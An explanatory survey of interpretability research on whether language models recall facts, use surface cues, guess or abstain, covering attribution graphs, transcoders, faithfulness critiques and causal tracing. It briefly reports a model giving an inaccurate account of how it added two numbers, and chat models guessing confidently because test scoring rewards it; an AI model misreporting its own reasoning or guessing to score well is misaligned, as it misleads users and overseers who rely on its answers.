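# Whether language models recall facts, compute answers or guess, as shown by circuit analysis

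## What recalling, computing and guessing mean inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts well which words come next. Given the opening "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may correctly produce "Sweden". Training may have stored this author's birthplace in the weights, or the weights may hold nothing about her birth, only a loose association between Swedish-sounding names and Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to criticize influential studies of how models recall facts, which had looked only at correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them.

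Saynova and colleagues found evidence for this complaint when they rechecked the 1,209 prompts behind one of those studies, all of which GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly. In 510 of them, a surface cue could account for the answer. About 365 have subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorised the fact. The two groups share 172 prompts, so roughly 700 of the 1,209 may not be recall. That figure is uncertain because the check for cues shows only that a cue was available, and the check for obscurity uses Wikipedia page views as a proxy. To find out which route a model took, researchers have to look at what happens between the prompt and the answer. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and a *circuit* is the set of internal components responsible for one particular behaviour.

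### Kinds of answer

*Recall* means producing an answer from a specific fact stored in the model's weights. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore", and Singapore stays among its top three predictions across seven wordings of the prompt. No cue in the name or the phrasing seems to explain this answer.

A *heuristic answer* is just as confident but comes from a surface cue. The same model completes "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan", although Saynova and colleagues took that name from a name generator, so there was no fact to recall. The cue can also be the phrasing of the prompt. For the equally fictitious Balo Windhair, the model gives "Canada", apparently because it tends to put "Canada" after that phrase whoever the subject is.

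A *guess* is an answer of the right type, such as a city or a sport, that no stored fact or calculation determines. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia" (the correct answer is Berlin), but only under one wording of the question. Guesses are not sharply distinct from heuristic answers, because a guess at a birthplace will still lean towards places that often appear in such sentences. In practice, an answer counts as a guess rather than a heuristic answer if it changes when the question is reworded.

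*Computation* means deriving the answer from the inputs through intermediate results. The standard example is 36+59, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Here too the output alone is poor evidence, because a large model could in principle have stored all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Asking the model does not help much either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but their tracing of its internal steps showed a different procedure.

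*Abstention* means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and replies that it can find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls this "knowledge refusal", and *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) calls it "knowledge abstention". Both names distinguish it from refusing harmful requests, which a model may well do by other means. When a model should abstain but answers anyway, it often produces a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported answer presented as fact.

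### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are all *transformers*, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

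Each layer has two parts. Its *attention heads* move information from one token position to another. Its *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms information within a single position and has no access to the others. Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each reads the vector and adds its own result to it, so that every position carries a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, the total at one position after $L$ layers is

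$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_l$ is what the attention heads of layer $l$ add, and $m_l$ is what its MLP layer adds. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask which component contributed what.

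An attention head can fetch information only from its own position and earlier ones, which matters a good deal for factual questions. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the words "was born in" can't influence any information the model assembles about Lindgren at the last piece of her name. The model has to combine that information with the question at a later position.

After its last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again for the next. So a model's "answer" is its top-ranked token, and a high probability does not show that the model recalled it. A model can also predict "Japan" very confidently because a name sounds Japanese.

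### Base models, chat models and the reward for guessing

Developers train a *base model* only to continue text. They turn it into a *chat model* by training it further to act as an assistant. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a chat model, but it can behave like a base model when its input lacks the formatting that marks a conversation. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without this formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball" and an explanation of the game. With the formatting, it abstained.

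Pickleball is a reasonable output for a model that continues text. In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins that way goes on to name a sport and hardly ever says that the writer doesn't know. A model that spreads its probability over sports will therefore predict text better than one that doesn't, even if it has no information about the person.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this observation into a theorem. They compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take an even mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen plausible errors, and use the model itself as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

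$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which they argue is small after training. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the training text never gave the date, there is no pattern to learn, so the model's sorting is close to chance and the bound on the error rate approaches one. A related result covers facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

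The theorem applies to models that fit their training text closely, as base models do. It does not make errors unavoidable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none. The theorem gives a good reason to expect guesses, but it doesn't refer to layers or attention heads, so it doesn't show what a guess looks like inside the model or whether it looks different from recall.

Further training discourages guessing, though not consistently. The developers of Gemma 2, a family of Google models used in much of this research, trained the chat version on examples that encourage it to decline to answer when it lacks the facts. But most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue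 that this scoring is why chat models still guess confidently. They asked one such model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

### Features, steering and patching

An MLP layer consists of *neurons*, units that each output a single number. Stored knowledge about a concept such as Sweden usually can't be found in a single neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. But according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026),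 neurons that stand for a single concept can occur in the same layer as mixed ones, and a network may reserve them for its most important or frequent concepts.

Researchers therefore work with *features*, which some papers call "latents". A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a recognisable concept. A direction is a particular combination of many neurons' activity. A model can have many more such directions than neurons, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

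The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. It has an encoder, which converts a state $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original state from that list. In the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives, training minimises

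$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A handful of active features out of thousands then describes each state, and many of these features have a meaning people can understand. People or other models label the features afterwards by reading the passages of text on which they are active. A label such as "unknown name" is therefore an interpretation, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

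That a feature is active when a model answers does not show that it had anything to do with the answer. To test for influence, researchers intervene, which means changing something inside the model during a run and watching the output. The bluntest intervention is *steering*. One takes the direction $d$ of a feature and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

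In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the feature responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model's replies start to focus on the bridge. The number $\alpha$ can be large; to influence whether Gemma 2 declined to answer, Ferrando and colleagues chose values around twice the length of the residual stream vector.

*Activation patching* is more delicate, because it inserts a state that the model produced on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a pair of landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the state at one place with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the state at that place carries information about which landmark the prompt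 names. The experimenter then repeats the test at other places. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation would locate where the model handles language, but not where it handles the landmark.

Patching can also be done in two directions. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original state was *necessary*. If two components each carry the answer independently, disabling either one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, although restoring either would be enough. If the model needs both, disabling one breaks the behaviour and restoring only one does not bring it back. Much of the disagreement about abstention depends on results of this kind.

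### The claims in dispute

Using these tools and attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to one another on a single prompt, researchers have made claims that are hard to reconcile.

Saynova and colleagues argue that language models use different mechanisms to recall and to guess. In their experiments, recall depends heavily on the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, while guesses depend more on late layers at the end of the prompt.

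Lindsey and colleagues argue that the chat model they studied declines to answer by default, and that features responding to familiar names switch this default off. A hallucination can then occur when a name is familiar enough to switch it off but the model lacks the fact requested.

Che and Li doubt that such features are the main cause of abstention. In their tests on Gemma 2, a published feature for unknown names distinguishes known names from unknown ones, and steering with it strongly affects whether the model abstains. But at the values the feature takes on ordinary prompts, it accounts for only a small fraction of the difference in behaviour between known and unknown names.

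## How attribution graphs are built and how closely they match the model

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs both to support their claim about familiar names and to find the procedure behind 36+59. The method comes from a companion paper by the same team at Anthropic, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers build a more readable copy of a language model, trace how the copy arrives at a single token, and then intervene in the original to see whether it responds as the copy would. They worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku and with 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. An attribution graph describes the copy, so its value as evidence about the original depends on how alike the two are.

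### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a state into features, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer turned one state into another. A *transcoder* is a similar network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, with a few active features in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Ameisen and colleagues adopted a variant, the *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

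The encoder computes the feature values $a^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is one feature's direction, and the product measures how far the residual stream points along it. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero and leaves larger values alone, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then approximates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

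$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises a reconstruction loss, here measured against the real MLP output $y^\ell$, plus a sparsity loss:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

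Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the experimenter chooses. The vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is everything feature $i$ writes to all layers, joined end to end. A later criticism of the method depends on this definition.

The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. The *replacement model* uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLP layers and keeps its attention heads.

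### From the replacement model to a graph

The replacement model is slightly wrong at every layer, and its errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study. At every layer and token position, they add a fixed vector, called an *error node*, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's approximation. They also record the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier position, and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and they hold both constant.

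The result is the *local replacement model*, which gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

What the freezing does provide is simple arithmetic. Between one feature and the next there is now only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has an exact value, the *edge weight*:

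$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The factor $a_s$ is the source's value on this prompt. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes by which the source's output can reach the target without passing through another feature, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. The target's input is then the sum of its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

and the target is active if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold. The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

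As an example with invented numbers, suppose a graph has three nodes: a Dallas feature with the value 4, a Texas feature with a threshold of 1.5, and the output token "Austin".

| Edge | Value of source | Weight $w$ | Contribution $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dallas → "Austin" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The Texas feature receives an input of 2, which is above its threshold, so it takes the value 2. "Austin" receives 3 + 1 = 4, and the 3 comes through the Texas feature. According to the graph, setting that feature to zero should therefore lower the score of "Austin" from 4 to 1. If the same change in the original model lowered the score only to 3, the graph would have overstated the Texas feature's effect.

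Thresholds make the effects of larger changes harder to predict. Halving the Dallas feature cuts the input to the Texas feature to 1, which is below the threshold. The Texas feature switches off, and "Austin" drops to 0.5 rather than the 2 that simple proportion would give. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation in calculus, which matches a curve closely near one point but less well further away.

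### Pruning, grouping and intervening

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the sign of each edge and divide it by the total flowing into its target. This gives a matrix $N$ of shares. Adding up the influence along paths of every length gives

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

In the invented example, the Texas feature's influence on "Austin" is 0.75. The Dallas feature's influence is 0.25 directly and 0.75 through Texas, for a total of 1. The procedure keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges among those nodes that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

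A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes. The researchers label the features and group those that seem to do the same job on the prompt being studied into a *supernode*. They group them because single features tend to be too specific. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

This grouping takes considerable judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, for instance, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping. As a control, it compares intervening on a labelled group with intervening on the same number of randomly chosen features, spread over the same layers but outside every labelled group.

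The last step is to intervene in the original model. The experimenter changes the value of a supernode's features, calculates how this alters the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, fixes those outputs, and runs the rest of the model from there. Attention patterns stay frozen here too. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because the edge and the experiment use the same arithmetic. It is more informative to test whether B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

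### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns a probability of 98% to "Austin". The model could reach this answer by combining two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It could also have stored a direct association between Dallas and Austin, perhaps because a similar sentence appeared in its training text.

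Lindsey and colleagues found both a multi-step route and a shortcut in the attribution graph. In the multi-step route, the Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of features related to Texas. In parallel, features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming some capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. The shortcut is an edge that goes straight from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" group.

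They tested the chain by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to −2 times its original value. Inhibiting the Dallas features suppressed the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely intact. The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), as expected if it was still going to name a state capital but had lost the information about which state. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features instead, the model's completions were not capitals.

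In the most striking test, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same question about Oakland to find a group of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. With Georgia features, from a prompt about Savannah, it answered "Atlanta". Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", though the experimenters had to switch these on four times as strongly, perhaps because none of the three is a US state.

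The swap is good evidence that later steps use the information in the state features, because the prompt doesn't mention California and the experimenters left the Dallas features alone. It is much weaker evidence of how heavily the model relies on the Texas step when nobody interferes. A transcoder feature is never negative on ordinary text, so multiplying the Texas features by −2 both removes the Texas information and pushes against it, which could overwhelm the shortcut too. The experiments therefore support the existence of a two-step route but don't measure how much it contributes to the answer.

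Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 using *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method, and found Texas features there as well. The intervention lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 30%. They had to multiply the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The effect was smaller than in Haiku, even though the intervention was stronger.

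### How closely the copy matches

The simplest comparison is to run the replacement model without error nodes and check whether its top token matches the original model's. With the largest transcoder for 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found agreement on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that 18L completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude tokens that are too easy to predict. Agreement on ordinary text may therefore be higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest model in the open Qwen-3 family, on the study's own narrow set of prompts.

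The 50% figure applies to 18L and not to Haiku, the model behind the Dallas example and the account of abstention. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, against 11.5% for 18L. The 50% figure also doesn't mean that half of all attribution graphs are wrong, because the graphs describe the local replacement model, in which error nodes add back what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. A graph explains less of the model's computation when more of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

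Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the graph scored 0.61 and 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A graph could score well and still be wrong, because these scores measure how much of it people can read.

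Ideally, the copy would use the same steps as the original, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call *mechanistic faithfulness*. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, since very different procedures can put the same list in order. Matching outputs therefore don't show that the steps match, so researchers have to disturb both systems and compare how they react.

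In one such test, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, set each feature to zero in turn, and measured how downstream features changed in the original model. They then compared the size of each change with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is respectable, but part of the agreement may come from direct edges, for which the procedure nearly guarantees a match.

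Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared how their internal states shifted. One layer later, the two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the shift became less accurate gradually, while its size could become wildly wrong, and this was worse with larger transcoders. They suspect the cause is that normalisation is frozen in the replacement model, whereas in the original it would shrink a state that had become too large.

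The Dallas experiments may have succeeded despite these numbers because the interventions are coarse. An intervention usually changes a whole supernode over whichever range of layers produces the largest effect, and the test is whether the activity of other groups goes up or down. A graph makes far more detailed predictions, about every feature at every layer. The results so far support using graphs to predict effects over a few layers, but they give much less reason to trust the details of a long chain.

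### What a graph leaves out

The method fails on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the graph could not show why. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. If features for a familiar name switch off the features that would make a chat model decline to answer, a graph of the resulting answer will not show the ones that were switched off. Ameisen and colleagues could include them only because they had compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown Michael Batkin and knew which features to look for.

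Frozen attention causes a more general problem. An attention head determines which earlier positions to take information from and transforms the information it takes. An attribution graph shows how the information is transformed, but not why the head attends to those positions. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model took that word rather than another, which is the interesting part of this example.

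The same gap can hide factual recall. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model told 1945 from 1776.

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of what was missing. A head's preference for a position, before competition with other positions, depends on the product of two states: the one at the position doing the fetching (the query) and the one at the position it might fetch from (the key). If each state is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

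$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the direction and value of a feature at the query position, $v_j$ and $a_j$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. A large term means that the pair of features draws the head's attention to the key position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they can tell which heads are worth explaining.

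For the question about the war, the experimenters found heads that favour positions where "correct answer" features are active, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test whether the heads used these features, they suppressed them on 1945 and added them to another option, and the model's choice changed accordingly. In the Aunt Sally sentence, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles led the relevant heads to attend to "Sally". When the experimenters removed this feature from what those heads could match against, Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead.

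Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to separate the contributions of individual attention heads, but the path through an MLP layer is then no longer simple arithmetic, and an edge may hold only for the exact prompt. Their scores also don't fully explain why a head attends to one position rather than another.

Work on attention has continued since. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable components. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what an attention head does across many texts. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, now offers graphs that include attention. This work matters for questions about abstention because a model may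 attend differently to names it has facts about than to names it doesn't.

### When several steps become one

The most serious doubt about the graphs concerns their cross-layer design. Ameisen and colleagues chose it because models often represent the same information in several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from *per-layer transcoders*, whose features write to a single layer, contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. A cross-layer transcoder needs to represent Copenhagen only once, near the start. On an analogy prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

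But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph included none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if these interactions occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates the failure in a network simple enough for the right answer to be known. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

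$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ equals 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only if both pairs differ. The network therefore works in two steps, and the second uses nothing but the results of the first.

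A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers of the network perfectly. With enough pressure towards sparsity, however, it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four handled the remaining cases. A graph of this transcoder would show a lookup table, with the inputs leading directly to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps, because their first-layer features could not write to the second layer.

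The sparsity loss explains why this happens. It penalizes each feature according to the length of its concatenated output vectors, which grows more slowly than the sum of their separate lengths. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while four separate features with the same output have a combined length of 4. Ignoring the flattening effect of the tanh, the penalty for one early feature that writes to all four layers is half the penalty for four features that each write to one. Training therefore favors the single early feature whenever it reconstructs the outputs equally well, regardless of how the original model computes them.

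It is harder to establish whether this happens in real language models, because nobody knows their true circuits, but there are signs that it does. In the small version of GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Some of this is intended, since a feature that does persist through ten layers also appears only once, in the first of them. These figures alone don't show how much of the effect comes from merging repeated features and how much from leaving out steps the model performs.

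The Dallas prompt has the same structure as the toy network, with Texas as the intermediate result. If the transcoder tends to remove such steps, the Texas features are fairly strong evidence of a real intermediate step, because they appeared in the graph anyway. The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful. It might be a real association in Haiku, or part of the two-step route that the transcoder has compressed into one step. For the same reason, a cross-layer graph without intermediate steps does not show that a model simply looked the answer up.

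In one case from Gemma 2, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs explain the same prediction very differently. The model has memorised the MIT licence, a standard text that software developers attach to their code, and correctly predicts "sell" after a list of verbs ending in "sublicense, and/or". In the cross-layer graph, the answer comes almost directly from features for individual words, which suggests pure memorisation. In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. The verb features also respond to lists in unrelated texts. Moderately inhibiting the verb features made the model predict "selling" in the real licence and shifted its predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. These results favour the per-layer account of the verb features, but they don't establish how much the model relies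 on memory.

### Alternatives to the cross-layer transcoder

Per-layer transcoders are an alternative to cross-layer ones, and Hanna and colleagues' library supports them for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen-3. They cannot skip a layer as the toy example did, but their graphs are longer, and one missing feature in a chain can make everything before it untraceable. On the patent-office prompt, the per-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the cross-layer graph.

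Per-layer replacement models are not clearly more faithful than cross-layer ones either. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both kinds, the directions of the resulting changes matched those in the original model about equally well. The per-layer models had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest versions their errors then accumulated slightly faster. In Olah's toy example, too, a transcoder reproduces a computation by a different mechanism from the original. Agreement between the two kinds of graph is therefore reassuring but not proof, and when they disagree, neither is automatically more trustworthy.

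Researchers could also change the cross-layer transcoder. Applying the sparsity penalty to a feature once for every layer it writes to would remove the advantage of using one feature to write to many layers. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers would prevent it from skipping far ahead, though the transcoder could still represent a two-step computation within those layers as a single step.

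Instead of analyzing a copy of a model, researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that the models' own connections might be simple enough to read. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but also presents evidence that the circuits extracted from such models can differ from what the models compute.

The cleanest check is to break the connection between two steps in the original model. The model should still produce its answer if the later layer only reinforces what the earlier one wrote, but should fail, as the toy network does, if the later layer transforms an intermediate result into something new. For the Dallas prompt, the test would block later layers from reading the Texas information, without adding a signal that opposes it, and measure how much of the 98% probability for "Austin" remains.

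## The case that recalled facts and guesses take different paths

Researchers traced factual recall for several years before attribution graphs existed. Their methods disturb the original model directly, so the results don't depend on how well a copy matches it. But they give less detail than attribution graphs, because they show that a layer matters at a particular word but not which concepts it represents there.

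### Where a stored fact enters the prediction

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching that they call *causal tracing*. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal, and they save its internal states. In the second run they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually costs the model its answer, "Seattle". In the third they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one layer and one token. The amount by which the answer recovers is the *indirect effect* of that state:

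$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o),$$

where $o$ is the answer from the first run.

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 points. The MLP layers accounted for most of this, with a peak effect of 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. States near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there, but the peak at the name was a new finding. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers receive a name and output stored properties of what it refers to, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

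In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the information travels using *attention knockout*, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a run of neighbouring layers. When they cut it off from the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt at earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore seems to receive the question first and the information about the name afterwards.

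Geva and colleagues also converted the state at the end of the name into scores over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, and early MLP layers were mainly responsible for adding them. Because the name comes before the question, the model gathers this information whatever the question is. Attention heads then extract the requested attribute. The researchers observed this pattern in about 70% of predictions.

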